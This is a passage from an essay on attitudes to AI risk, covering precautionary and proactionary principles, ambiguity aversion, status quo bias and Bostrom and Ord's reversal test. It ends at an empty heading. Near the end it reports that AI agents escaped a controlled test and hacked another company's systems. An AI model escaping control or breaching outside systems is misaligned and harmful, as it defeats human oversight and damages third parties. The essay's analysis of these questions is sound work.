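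According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, an inventor who bears the burden of proof only has to meet some agreed standard. Critics sometimes mistakenly assume that the inventor must prove safety with certainty, which would stop nearly everything. Suppose a regulator accepts a claim only when the evidence makes it at least 90 per cent likely, and a new pesticide is 60 per cent likely to be safe. Neither the maker nor its opponents can meet the standard, so the pesticide stays off the market if the burden is on the maker and can be sold if the burden is on the opponents. A pesticide that is 95 per cent likely to be safe would be allowed under either rule. Who bears the burden therefore matters most for technologies that nobody understands well, such as advanced AI.

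The Statement on Superintelligence is close to the strong version, since its prohibition would last until scientists were broadly satisfied about safety. But OpenAI's proposed capability thresholds also put a burden of proof on developers, so a lab-led plan can be precautionary in this sense, and much then depends on who judges the proof.

### More's proactionary principle

In 2004, the philosopher Max More led the drafting of an alternative to the precautionary principle at a summit of the Extropy Institute, which promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits. More argues in *The Proactionary Principle* that the freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity, so those who propose restrictions should have to justify them. Restrictions can be acceptable if the possible harm is both severe and significantly probable, and if they are in proportion to it. A revised version, *The Proactionary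 Principle* (2005), adds that every decision should come with a trigger for reconsidering it.

More also wants regulators to give as much weight to the benefits people lose when a technology is restricted as to the harm the technology does. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can name the patient an uninvented drug would have saved. Econlib (2007), an economics website, traces the whole principle to opportunity cost, the value of what a choice rules out. Bostrom applies the same idea in his case for launching superintelligence early, where he counts the deaths that occur during a delay against delaying.

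More lists chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays as benefits that people would have lost under a precautionary approach. The list is selective, as all three turned out well. A defender of precaution could cite asbestos, whose link to lung disease was often established too late to prevent severe harm. More also exaggerates how one-sided the precautionary principle is. The Rio version covers only cost-effective measures, and the Wingspread statement requires people to examine every alternative, including doing nothing. But neither text explains how to weigh a lost benefit against a harm.

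That weighting can reverse a decision even among people trying to be careful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and officials can either add iron acetate or leave the lake alone. Scientists have three different opinions about what would happen. The death of the lake counts as −12, and the chemical's harm to animals that drink the water counts as −5.

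| | The chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

One cautious rule, called maximin, is to pick the option with the better worst outcome, which here means doing nothing. Another, called minimax regret, is to work out how much worse each option could turn out than the other, and pick the one where that gap is smaller. If the chemical would have saved the lake, doing nothing turns out 7 points worse than adding it, while adding it is never more than 5 points worse than doing nothing, so this rule means adding it. Two people who agree on every number in the table can therefore make opposite choices if they use different rules. Hansson considers maximin the truly precautionary rule, but Chisholm and Clarke prefer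 minimax regret because it gives some weight to benefits forgone.

### A new left and right?

The sociologist Steve Fuller and his co-author Veronika Lipińska expect the dispute between the two principles to reorganise politics. In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One*, Fuller predicts a "90-degree revolution" in which left-wing communitarians join right-wing traditionalists on the precautionary side, and left-wing technocrats join right-wing libertarians on the proactionary side. More (2010) similarly calls the precautionary principle "ultra-conservative" without meaning that it is right-wing.

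Some of the politics of AI fits Fuller's prediction. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, who agree on little else, have both backed a ban on superintelligence. But the nanotechnology experiment is evidence against the prediction. People who favoured traditional social ranks saw more benefit in nanotechnology after reading about it, whereas Fuller's theory would group them with the worried communitarians. And in the 2026 AP-NORC poll, Democrats were clearly more likely than Republicans to say that AI is developing too fast. The division between precautionary and proactionary attitudes seems to cut across the left-right division without having replaced it.

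### Argument, interest or temperament?

Both principles rest on arguments, which people can reconsider. An engineer who welcomes new reactors and genetically modified crops but wants to halt superintelligence has probably concluded that AI is different, since she doesn't have a precautionary temperament. Temperament would better explain the views of someone who opposes all three and gives a different reason each time.

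The philosopher Per Sandin comes close to making precaution a matter of character. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his version of the precautionary principle is to do what a cautious agent would do in the circumstances. He treats caution as a virtue, like courage or honesty, that requires more than a nervous disposition. His cautious agent learns from past failures of regulation and is unlikely to choose a precaution that does more harm than good overall. This takes judgement about facts, so two cautious people could still disagree about AI.

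How much proof people demand may also depend on what they stand to gain. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) gives the example of fossil fuel companies, which profit from starting production early and don't bear the full cost of contamination, while other people do better if everyone waits until more is known about the harm to their water. Similarly, an AI executive might be proactionary and an illustrator precautionary because of their jobs, and survey researchers who didn't ask about jobs could mistake this for a difference in temperament.

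### Attention to gains and losses

The two attitudes may stem from a trait psychologists call regulatory focus, a theory Tory Higgins set out in 1997. In a promotion focus, people pay attention to possible gains and are most bothered by missing an opportunity, while in a prevention focus, they pay attention to possible losses and their duties and are most bothered by making a mistake. Everyone does both, but people differ in which comes more easily, and circumstances can bring out either. *The Proactionary Imperative* (2013), a post from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, applies the theory to government, describing precautionary policymakers as focused on preventing the worst outcomes and proactionary ones as focused on promoting the best opportunities.

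Higgins and his colleagues have tested the theory mostly in the laboratory. In one early experiment, Crowe and Higgins asked people whether they had seen items on an earlier list. People whose instructions emphasised gains were readier to answer yes, and so risked more false recognitions, while those whose instructions emphasised losses were readier to answer no.

A prevention focus doesn't always make people cautious. In 2010 Scholer and colleagues studied people who had just lost money on an investment. Those with a prevention focus preferred a risky option when it was their only chance of breaking even. Someone with this focus who sees ageing and disease as losses already under way might therefore gamble on AI to stop them. The trait is also hard to measure. Summerville and Roese reported in 2008 that scores on two widely used questionnaires were largely uncorrelated, so a study's result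 could depend on which one it used.

None of these experiments concerned technology policy. The idea that regulatory focus affects people's views on AI strategy is a reasonable guess, but testing it would require a study that measures both.

### A survey of precaution and AI

Palm and colleagues measured the two attitudes more directly. In May 2024 they surveyed 1,330 American adults from a commercial panel, matched to the census on age, gender, education, race and region but not randomly selected. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. They also rated how far they agreed that Silicon Valley's innovators should have the freedom to innovate while planning intelligently for side effects.

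The table shows how many points each outcome changed on a seven-point scale for each extra point of agreement. The models controlled for the other statement, use of tools such as ChatGPT, trust in science and personal characteristics.

| Outcome | Precaution statement | Silicon Valley statement |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about eight possible results of AI | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| Support for further development of AI | −0.07 | 0.38 |
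| Belief that benefits outweigh risks | −0.16 | 0.36 |
| Belief that AI's effects will be positive | −0.10 | 0.31 |

Someone who strongly agreed with the precaution statement would be about 1.3 points more concerned about AI than someone who strongly disagreed, but only 0.4 points less supportive of developing it. Given the margin of error, the effect on support could be close to zero (p = 0.020, although the paper's text describes it as below 0.01). Agreement with the Silicon Valley statement made a much larger difference to support, at 2.3 points across the scale.

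So precautionary attitudes predicted worry much better than they predicted opposition. People can want scientists to understand the problems first and still want the work to continue. The Silicon Valley statement may have been a better predictor because it comes close to restating support for development, and partly reflects trust in technology companies.

Both statements also mention AI or its side effects, so they are poor measures of a general attitude to technology. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues avoided this problem in their questions on techno-scepticism, but a person who likes technology can still want proof of safety. It would be better to ask people about the burden of proof for pesticides, medicines and reactors, and only then about AI.

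Palm and colleagues found no clear difference between either party's supporters and other respondents in concern about AI or support for its development. This mildly supports Fuller's claim, but their models controlled for attitudes that might themselves differ by party. They also don't report an R squared, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement the models explain.

### Seeing a risk without acting on it

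Some of the people who build AI report a substantial risk and keep building it. In a 2022 survey of researchers who had recently published at two leading machine learning conferences, 48 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, with human extinction as an example. This puzzled Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who saw little alarm in how the field talked. Only about 17 per cent of those invited replied, so the figure may not represent the field.

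Bensinger suggests that several habits of mind partly explain the gap, including confusing a conservative prediction with a conservative decision. In an example he borrows from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, a cautious accountant planning a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, much of it heavy trucks. A researcher who predicts that AI will have modest effects may feel careful, but relying on that prediction is like building the bridge for the accountant's traffic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar conflict in regulation. Scientists ordinarily try hardest to avoid claiming a link that doesn't exist, but a regulator who misses a real link may let a dangerous substance through.

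Bensinger also thinks researchers are waiting for an unmistakable warning that will never come, because early signs are always open to dispute and nobody wants to be the first to look panicky. In his view, they also judge future systems by familiar ones, although a harmless program that plays the board game Go is reassuring only if future systems resemble it in the ways that matter. Finally, he thinks they see extinction as abstract, like a myth, so it feels less serious to them than one child's illness.

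He isn't neutral, since he thinks disaster is very likely and lists only mistakes made by people less worried than he is. Someone on the other side could write a similar list about worried people, perhaps starting with being too easily persuaded by vivid stories.

A commenter's deeper objection is that Bensinger treats these researchers as if they shared his picture of the world and made bad choices within it. The commenter thinks the real divide is over how far to trust abstract arguments when there is little direct evidence. Many researchers may have no settled probability of catastrophe, so the number they give in a survey means very little.

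This seems a better explanation for people who find the whole subject speculative, though it is also only an impression. If it is right, someone could be very cautious about proven dangers and still ignore the danger from advanced AI. Researchers could test it by giving some people a theoretical argument that advanced AI would resist control, and others a report of a real system that had done so. If the explanation holds, people with little patience for philosophy would respond mainly to the report.

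### Does precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong precautionary principle is useless as a guide because it rules out every option. If any possible risk to health requires regulation, a government can't allow AI, which might cause a disaster, but it can't halt AI either, since a halt might prevent new medicines that would have saved lives.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Sunstein is attacking a straw man, because most versions of the precautionary principle apply only to severe dangers, and the risks of acting and not acting are seldom equal. This reply holds for the Rio version, but the Wingspread statement sets no minimum severity of harm, so Sunstein's objection does count against it.

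Philosophers have responded by restricting the principle to catastrophes, and Sunstein himself has proposed such a version. Stephen Gardiner would have people choose the option with the best worst case only when four conditions hold: the probabilities are unknown or very unreliable, the other options could have unacceptable outcomes, those outcomes are realistic, and people care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.

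For superintelligence, the first two conditions are fairly easy to accept. Estimates of the risk vary enormously, and almost everyone considers extinction unacceptable. The dispute between Bensinger and his commenter about abstract argument is partly about whether extinction is a realistic outcome. The condition about gains is even harder to accept. In Bostrom's example, a person with 40 years left might gain more than a thousand years, and a seriously ill person might not find the guaranteed minimum acceptable. Climate change is an easier case because the philosopher Catriona McKinnon can compare a possible catastrophe with money spent unnecessarily.

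Restricting a technology may also risk catastrophe, just as developing it may. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed treaty would open some paths to authoritarian abuse. Because precautions can carry risks of their own, the philosopher Daniel Steel requires that a precaution be allowed by the same version of the precautionary principle that is used to justify it. A short pause meets this requirement more easily than Sanders's permanent ban, because governments can lift a pause if the danger turns out to be small. A halt of several decades is harder to defend on these grounds, since it would be permanent for many people alive today.

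### When the first error is final

More recommends learning by acting, and prefers compensation and repair to prohibition. This works only if people survive to learn from the mistake and be compensated for it. Fuller, in *The Proactionary Principle*, discusses a plan for research ships outside territorial waters, where vetted people could contract to take part in experiments normally considered too risky. He wants all the results made public, however bad. If a drug trial on such a ship failed, it would harm the volunteers, and everyone else could learn from it. An AI that escaped human control wouldn't be confined to the ship, so it would endanger the rest of humanity, who hadn't agreed to take part.

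More has a partial answer, since his principle gives irreversible harms priority over temporary ones. It also discounts a harm only to the extent that people could adapt to it, and nobody can adapt to extinction. But it puts known threats before hypothetical ones and immediate threats before distant ones, and an AI catastrophe will remain hypothetical until it happens. What the principle recommends therefore depends mostly on the reader's beliefs about the risk. Someone who puts it at 10 per cent could use the principle to argue for a pause, while someone who considers it speculation could use it to argue against one.

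Fuller's bolder answer is that failing to change in a changing world is "itself a formula for species extinction". This counts against a pause only if the dangers AI would remove during it, such as a severe pandemic, are greater than the danger AI would add, and Fuller doesn't compare the two.

A more practical defence of trial and error is that AI systems will probably have small failures before large ones, so developers can fix problems as they go. This is a good reason to release systems gradually and publish their failures. But small failures help developers prevent large ones only if the two are similar, and a safeguard that holds against a weak system may fail the first time a much stronger one has a reason to get around it.

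## Ambiguity aversion and status quo bias in the choice between pausing and continuing

Nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe, and some people may mind not knowing them as much as they mind the danger. Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of options whose probabilities are unknown. It differs from general risk tolerance, since a person can enjoy betting on a fair coin and still refuse a bet at unknown odds.

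Ambiguity aversion could lead people to oppose either pausing or continuing, because nobody has ever built a superintelligence or enforced a worldwide halt to AI. Status quo bias, a preference for an option because it is the current or default one, could also favour either choice, since people can disagree about which one is the default.

### Ellsberg's urns

The classic examples of ambiguity aversion come from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961), which describes choices that many reasonable people make but that don't fit any set of probabilities.

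In one example, an urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A player names a colour, draws one ball and wins $100 if it matches. Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred the first urn when betting on red, which suggests they thought the second urn had less than a 50 per cent chance of giving red. But they also preferred the first urn when betting on black, and the chances of red and black in the second urn can't both be below 50 per cent because they must add up to 100.

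His better-known example uses one urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Each of the four bets below pays $100.

| Bet | Winning colours | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 |
| B | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people preferred A to B and D to C. C is A with yellow added as a winning colour, and D is B with the same addition. According to the leading theory of the time, by the statistician Leonard Savage, adding the same prize to both bets shouldn't reverse anyone's preference.

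Ellsberg tried the examples on prominent economists and decision theorists. Some followed Savage's theory, but others, including Savage himself, violated it and stood by their choices after thinking them over. A minority consistently preferred the bets with unknown odds, so the examples don't show that everyone is averse to ambiguity. Ellsberg thought this minority was no less reasonable than the majority.

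### A worked example

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule for choices like these. A person first works out each option's expected value (its average outcome, weighted by probability) for every probability that seems possible. The person then combines the worst and best of these expected values:

V = a × (worst expected value) + (1 − a) × (best expected value)

Here *a* runs from 0 to 1 and measures ambiguity aversion. Someone with an *a* of 1 looks only at the worst expected value, and someone with an *a* of 0 looks only at the best.

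Suppose continuing to develop AI is worth 100 if it goes well and −1,000 if it ends in disaster. The chance of disaster is somewhere between 1 and 20 per cent, with a best guess of 5 per cent. (These numbers are invented.) At 1 per cent, the expected value of continuing is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89. It falls to 45 at the best guess and −120 at 20 per cent. A pause is worth 30 for certain.

Someone who relies on the best guess will continue, because continuing is worth 45 and pausing is worth 30. Under Hurwicz's rule, continuing is worth 89 − 209*a*, which drops below 30 once *a* exceeds about 0.28. That isn't much ambiguity aversion. A person with an *a* of 0.21 values continuing at 45, the same as someone who uses the best guess, so a fairly small increase from there reverses the choice.

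But the value of a pause might be uncertain too. Companies might move their research to countries with looser rules, or safety researchers might have to test their ideas on outdated models. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Suppose the expected value of a pause ranges from −100, if rivals don't stop, to 50. For someone with an *a* of 0.5, continuing is now worth −15.5 and the pause is worth −25, so continuing is again the better choice. The pause is better only if *a* is above about 0.66.

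Ambiguity aversion lowers the value of an option more when that option seems less well understood. Raising *a* by 0.1 lowers the value of continuing by 20.9 points, because its expected values span 209 points, but lowers the value of the uncertain pause by only 15, because its expected values span 150. More ambiguity aversion therefore still favours the pause in this example, though less than before. If the pause's expected values ranged from −200 to 50 instead, they would span 250 points, and more ambiguity aversion would favour continuing.

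In 1961, Ellsberg preferred a different rule, which combines the worst expected value with the best guess and gives the best guess more weight the more confident a person is in it. Under this rule, someone would choose to continue over a certain 30 only if the best guess had a weight above 0.91. If the best guess for the uncertain pause were also 30, the required weight would fall to 0.57. The two rules set different thresholds for continuing, but both make it more attractive when the effects of a pause are uncertain.

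In this example, a researcher could easily mistake a belief for a trait. If the highest plausible chance of disaster is 10 per cent instead of 20, the worst expected value of continuing rises to −10, and the certain pause is preferred only if *a* is above about 0.60. A person with an *a* of 0.5 would then continue, and might look bolder than someone with the same *a* who thinks the risk could be 20 per cent. To measure ambiguity aversion separately from beliefs about AI, researchers need to ask about something else, such as bets on urns.

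### Is it a stable trait?

People differ in their attitudes to ambiguity. Stephen Dimmock and colleagues reported in 2016 that, of more than 3,000 Americans surveyed, 52 per cent were averse to ambiguity, 38 per cent sought it and 10 per cent were neutral.

The best evidence that these differences last comes from the Netherlands, where Hans-Martin von Gaudecker and colleagues measured the same people's attitudes to ambiguity up to six times. They used bets on financial markets and climate change, which are closer to AI than bets on urns are. Attitudes varied widely between people but were stable over time and largely similar for the two subjects. However, one of the four groups the researchers identified made so many errors that its members' attitudes were hard to determine.

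When Peter Duersch and colleagues repeated an Ellsberg task after about two months, only a little over half of the participants chose consistently. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Dutch result, since one bet is a noisy measure and the Dutch team combined many. An AI poll with a single urn question would probably underestimate how much ambiguity aversion matters.

Ambiguity aversion also depends on how researchers present the choice. In 1995 Craig Fox and Amos Tversky asked students how much they would pay for a bet on an urn. Students who saw both urns offered about $24 on average for the one with known proportions and $15 for the one with unknown proportions. Students who saw only one urn offered about $18, whichever it was. People seem to mind unknown odds mainly when they can compare them with known ones. A poll that asks only whether to continue AI development may therefore reveal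 less ambiguity aversion than one that also offers a clearly described pause.

People also mind unknown odds less in subjects they think they understand. In experiments by Chip Heath and Tversky, people who felt knowledgeable about football or politics preferred betting on their own judgement to betting on a lottery with the same, known chance of winning. An AI engineer and a nurse might therefore be equally averse to ambiguity in general but react differently to advanced AI, because the engineer feels, rightly or wrongly, more competent to judge it.

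### Unlikely events and losses

Ambiguity aversion is most reliable when people have a moderate or good chance of winning something, as in Ellsberg's examples. Many experiments have found that people often prefer unknown odds when they are unlikely to win. For losses, people tend to avoid unknown odds if the loss is unlikely and prefer them if it is likely.

One explanation is that people treat vague odds as closer to 50-50 than they should. A vague chance of about 5 per cent then feels larger, which is attractive if it is the chance of a prize and unpleasant if it is the chance of a loss. A vague 90 per cent chance feels smaller, with the opposite effects.

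Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely would see vague odds as a reason not to continue. Someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain unless governments step in faces a likely loss, and might prefer an untested treaty because its effects are unknown. Both would lean towards a pause, the first to avoid ambiguity and the second to seek it. A study that looked for a single correlation between ambiguity aversion and support for a pause could miss this difference.

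The pattern for losses isn't firmly established, however. Martin Kocher and colleagues tested more than 500 people in 2018 and found the usual ambiguity aversion for moderately likely gains, but neutrality or a preference for ambiguity in the other cases they studied. Participants in these experiments could also lose only small sums, and nobody knows whether people who tolerate ambiguity about the contents of an urn also tolerate it about the odds of extinction.

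### Keeping what is already there

In 1988 the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser showed that people often favour an option because it is the current one. They asked students to imagine inheriting money from a great-uncle and choosing between shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some students were told only that they had inherited a large sum, while others were told that much of it was already in one of the four investments and that moving it would cost almost nothing. Students chose an investment much more often when much of the money was already in it.

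*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes similar results from a study of electricity customers in California. One group had reliable service and the other much less reliable service. Customers in both groups chose between six combinations of reliability and price, including their current one. In the first group, 60.2 per cent chose the service they already had, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service the other group had. In the second group, 58.3 per cent kept their unreliable service, and only 5.8 per cent chose the reliable service the first group had.

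Some of these customers may have had good reasons. A household used to power cuts might own a generator and gain little from paying for better service. The inheritance experiment is more convincing because the researchers assigned the existing investment themselves. A student could still have taken that investment as a sign of the great-uncle's good judgment, but later experiments have ruled out many of the other explanations that don't involve bias.

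Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, probably contributes to status quo bias. Most changes bring both gains and losses, so someone who gives the losses more weight will reject a change whose gains are slightly larger, and would also reject the reverse change if they had started from the other position. In AI policy, a person who relies on a chatbot every day would lose something definite under a strict ban, while the cures that a more advanced system might discover are only possible gains.

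Experiments like Samuelson and Zeckhauser's compare groups, so they show that labelling an option as the current one changes the average choice, but not that status quo bias is a trait, with the same people especially attached to the status quo every time. In 2003 the psychologist Shaul Oreg published a questionnaire on resistance to change, with statements about things like routines and changes of plan. A person who likes routine might want a pause because AI could disrupt work, or dislike one because a worldwide treaty would be a drastic change.

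### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

People may also stay with the status quo because it usually requires them to do nothing. Omission bias is a preference for harm from inaction over equal or smaller harm from action. In experiments published by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron in 1990, participants imagined a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children, and a vaccine that prevented the disease but could itself kill. Many would accept the vaccine only if it killed far fewer than 10 in 10,000, even though any number below 10 would save lives.

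In most examples of status quo bias, doing nothing also keeps things as they are, so it is hard to tell whether people prefer inaction or the status quo. Ritov and Baron separated the two in 1992 by describing situations that would change unless someone acted. Participants still tended to prefer inaction, which suggests that some apparent status quo bias is really omission bias. Maurice Schweitzer found evidence of both biases in 1994.

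In 2003, Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb found little evidence of omission bias in their own versions of the vaccine problem. A 2022 meta-analysis by Siu Kit Yeung and colleagues found a moderate bias on average, but the results varied widely.

What counts as inaction on AI depends on who is choosing. A legislator who votes against a pause leaves the companies alone, so inaction means letting them continue. An engineer who starts a training run is taking an action that could cause harm, so for her inaction means stopping. Omission bias could therefore lead the legislator to oppose a pause and the engineer to refuse to work on the next model, even if they agree about the danger.

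Members of the public neither train models nor pass laws, so they may instead ask whom they would blame for a bad outcome. If a treaty to pause AI delayed a cure, most people would probably blame the resulting deaths on the disease rather than the diplomats, but they would blame the company that built an AI system if it killed people. That difference would favour a pause, although most experiments on omission bias concern much simpler choices.

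### Which option is the status quo?

Bostrom and Ord point out that "status quo" can mean either the current state of something or what will happen if nobody intervenes. The two are the same for a lake with a steady water level, but not for one that is drying up. AI is more like the drying lake because it changes every month.

| Status quo | Option that keeps it |
|---|---|
| The AI systems people have now | A pause |
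| The present rate of improvement | Continuing at the same speed |
| Whatever happens if governments do nothing | Continuing at whatever speed companies choose |

Keeping current policy and keeping the current pace of progress can also conflict. If AI systems began to speed up AI research, progress would accelerate without any change in policy, and a government that wanted to keep the present pace would have to slow companies down. Attachment to the status quo could therefore lead a person to almost any position on AI, depending on which feature of the present they want to preserve.

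The choice of default also affects who bears the burden of proof, which the precautionary and proactionary principles assign to opposite sides. An opponent of a pause can point out that governments don't halt most new technologies, and a supporter can reply that humanity has always lived without superintelligence. Each chooses a default that favors their own side before they have discussed any evidence about AI.

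Analogies can also set the starting point. Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, where a healthy person can put the gun down. Bostrom rejects this comparison because people alive today are already in danger, with about 170,000 dying every day. He argues that neither building superintelligence nor forgoing it is a "risk-free baseline", so he compares the choice to a heart patient's instead.

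In an experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a change of baseline like this one reversed the majority's choice. Participants read about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options were to save 200 people for certain or take a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When the same outcomes were described as 400 deaths for certain or a one-third chance of no deaths, 78 per cent chose the gamble. People tend to take more risks when every option looks like a loss. Bostrom's description of the present as a fatal illness might therefore make them more willing to gamble on AI, while the Russian roulette comparison might make them more cautious.

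Better information could also explain such an effect, since a reader who had forgotten how many people die of old age learns something relevant from Bostrom. But not everyone who hears his baseline accepts it. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

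A pause could itself become the status quo. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany ordered its oldest nuclear reactors to shut down for three months, and they never reopened. Critics of an AI pause fear the same outcome, because people who would never have voted for a permanent ban might still vote to leave one in place. The German case doesn't prove this, since many Germans had opposed nuclear power for decades. But the wording of a pause would affect how easily it continued. A pause could be written to expire after two years unless legislators renewed it, whereas the open-ended prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence would stay in force by default.

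### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord designed a test to detect status quo bias in arguments about human enhancement. Many people think it would be bad to make everyone more intelligent, even by a safe method. Most of them would presumably also think it bad to make everyone less intelligent. If both views are right, human intelligence is already at the best level, or at least better than any level close to it. This would be a surprising coincidence, so Bostrom and Ord ask anyone who rejects both changes to explain why the present level is so good. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely reason for their view.

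The same test applies to the pace of AI development. Someone who opposes a slowdown should ask whether speeding it up would be good. If they think it would also be bad, they need a reason to think the present pace is about right.

Bostrom and Ord discuss several possible reasons for keeping human intelligence at its current level. One is that evolution has already tuned it, as it has probably tuned the size of the heart relative to the body. Competition between companies also shapes the pace of AI development, but it gives little reason to expect the best pace for humanity. A company doesn't pay for most of the harm that a catastrophe would do to other people, which makes it too fast. It also doesn't receive all the benefits of a cure, which could make it too slow.

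Another reason is the burden a change would impose. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would have to replace clothes, vehicles and buildings. Slowing AI would require work such as inspecting data centres, and speeding it up would give schools and courts less time to adjust. These burdens could justify leaving the pace alone if the gains from changing it were small, but few people who argue about AI think the gains are small.

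A third reason to favor the status quo is the risk that a change might turn out much worse than expected. Bostrom and Ord reply that it might also turn out much better. In their view, uncertainty supports the status quo only if the possible harms outweigh the possible gains when both are weighted by probability. For AI, that comparison depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which is disputed.

Most people with strong views on AI strategy pass the test easily because they want the pace to change. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries. Accelerationists want a faster pace. In the AP-NORC poll, only the 27 per cent of American adults who thought the pace about right would have to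 justify their answer, and some of them may have chosen it because they had no opinion.

The test is harder for supporters of a pause to pass when it is applied to AI's capability instead of its pace. Most of them don't want to delete the AI systems people already use, so they seem to think that both more and less capable AI would be worse. Bostrom and Ord make a similar complaint about the President's Council on Bioethics, which worried about longer lives but didn't want shorter ones. Supporters of a pause have a better answer than the Council did. They can argue that people have some experience with today's AI and that a mistake with a much more capable system might be irreversible, without claiming that today's AI is the best possible. Development can also resume after a pause.

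### Reversing twice

Bostrom and Ord's second test is meant to deal with costs and risks as well. Suppose a poison in the water supply lowers everyone's intelligence, and doctors use a permanent treatment to restore it. Years later, the poison begins to disappear, and people will become more intelligent than they were at the start unless someone adds more poison. Almost nobody would add more, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that the treatment would have been good even without the poison.

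Suppose someone thinks the present pace of AI is right. A glut of cheap chips is about to double that pace, and this person would support government limits that halve it again. When the glut ends, the limits will hold AI to half its original pace. If the person would still keep them, there is a good case for imposing them today, even without a glut. If the person would lift them, their preference for the original pace is at least consistent.

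The test can also be applied to speeding up AI development. Suppose a chip shortage halves the pace, subsidies restore it, and the shortage then ends. Someone who would keep the subsidies, and so let AI develop at twice the original pace, has a reason to support them now. These scenarios omit details such as how long the disruption lasts and what people learn about AI in the meantime. A person who had seen five years of safe progress under the limits might sensibly keep them for that reason alone.

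### Objections to the test

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise. He also thinks they describe the burden of proof unclearly and overlook one way of meeting it.

Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that large changes are a problem for their reversal test. It would be a coincidence if the best pace for AI were within 1 per cent of the present one, but not if it were somewhere between a complete halt and twice the present pace. Someone can therefore reject both a total pause and all-out acceleration without claiming that the present pace is ideal. The test is more useful against someone who also rejects every small adjustment.

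It also needs a single quantity that can go up or down. The pace of AI combines many, including spending on chips, the number of researchers and how soon companies release their models. A person might want safety research to go faster and training runs to grow more slowly, and a question about "the pace" would make that person seem content with the status quo.

Bostrom and Ord also infer too much when they say that status quo bias must have affected someone's earlier judgement if their considered judgement changes after the test. A clever thought experiment can lead people away from a sound judgement as well as towards one. The philosopher Jacob Nebel argues that a preference for existing things of value can be rational, in which case failing the test needn't be a mistake. A person might also have the opposite bias and favour AI because it is new. Bostrom and Ord recognise that opponents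 of enhancement could allege this bias, but the reversal test wouldn't detect it, since a person who always wants more change passes.

### Testing the wording of polls

Small changes in wording can affect how people answer questions about bans. In an American experiment that Donald Rugg reported in 1941, 62 per cent of people said that the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46 per cent said it should forbid them, though the two policies are the same in practice. "Forbid" may sound harsher than "not allow", which sounds more like withholding permission. A poll that asks whether governments should prohibit superintelligence might therefore find less support for a ban than one that asks whether they should allow it, though the effect could be different for AI than for free speech.

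Measuring status quo bias requires randomly varying which option is presented as the default, and polls on slowing AI seldom do this. Researchers could randomly give each respondent one of three questions. The first would simply ask respondents to choose between a two-year pause and continued development. The second would say that companies are developing more capable models and ask whether governments should let them continue or impose the pause. The third would ask respondents to imagine that the pause is already in force and say whether governments should extend it for two years or let development resume.

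If 50 per cent chose the pause in the second version and 60 per cent in the third, changing the default would have shifted the choices of a tenth of respondents. About 390 people per version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size. The researchers would have to tell respondents that the imaginary pause had been neither a success nor a failure, because respondents might otherwise assume that governments had good reasons for it. The researchers could also ask everyone to choose between Ellsberg's urns beforehand, and give half of each group a detailed account of how a pause would work. If ambiguity aversion affects people's views on AI strategy, the detailed account should increase support for a pause most among those who avoided the unknown urn.

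## Trust in governments and companies

A detailed plan for a pause will reassure only people who trust whoever has to carry it out. Hardly anyone outside the AI companies can inspect a model or repeat a safety test, so most people judge the danger partly by how much they trust those in charge. Airline passengers similarly can't examine the engines, so they rely on their trust in the airline and its inspectors.

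Sometimes the companies lack the knowledge too. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, OpenAI revealed in the summer of 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and neither company had known at first. The public has to rely on other people's accounts to judge how serious this was.

A pause depends on trust in governments, though a person might believe a government can shut down a data centre and fear it because it has that power. A lab-led plan depends on trust in companies. Acceleration relies less on institutions, but its supporters still have to trust that the technology will mostly work safely, or that someone will repair the damage when it doesn't.

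### A survey of trust and support for slowing AI

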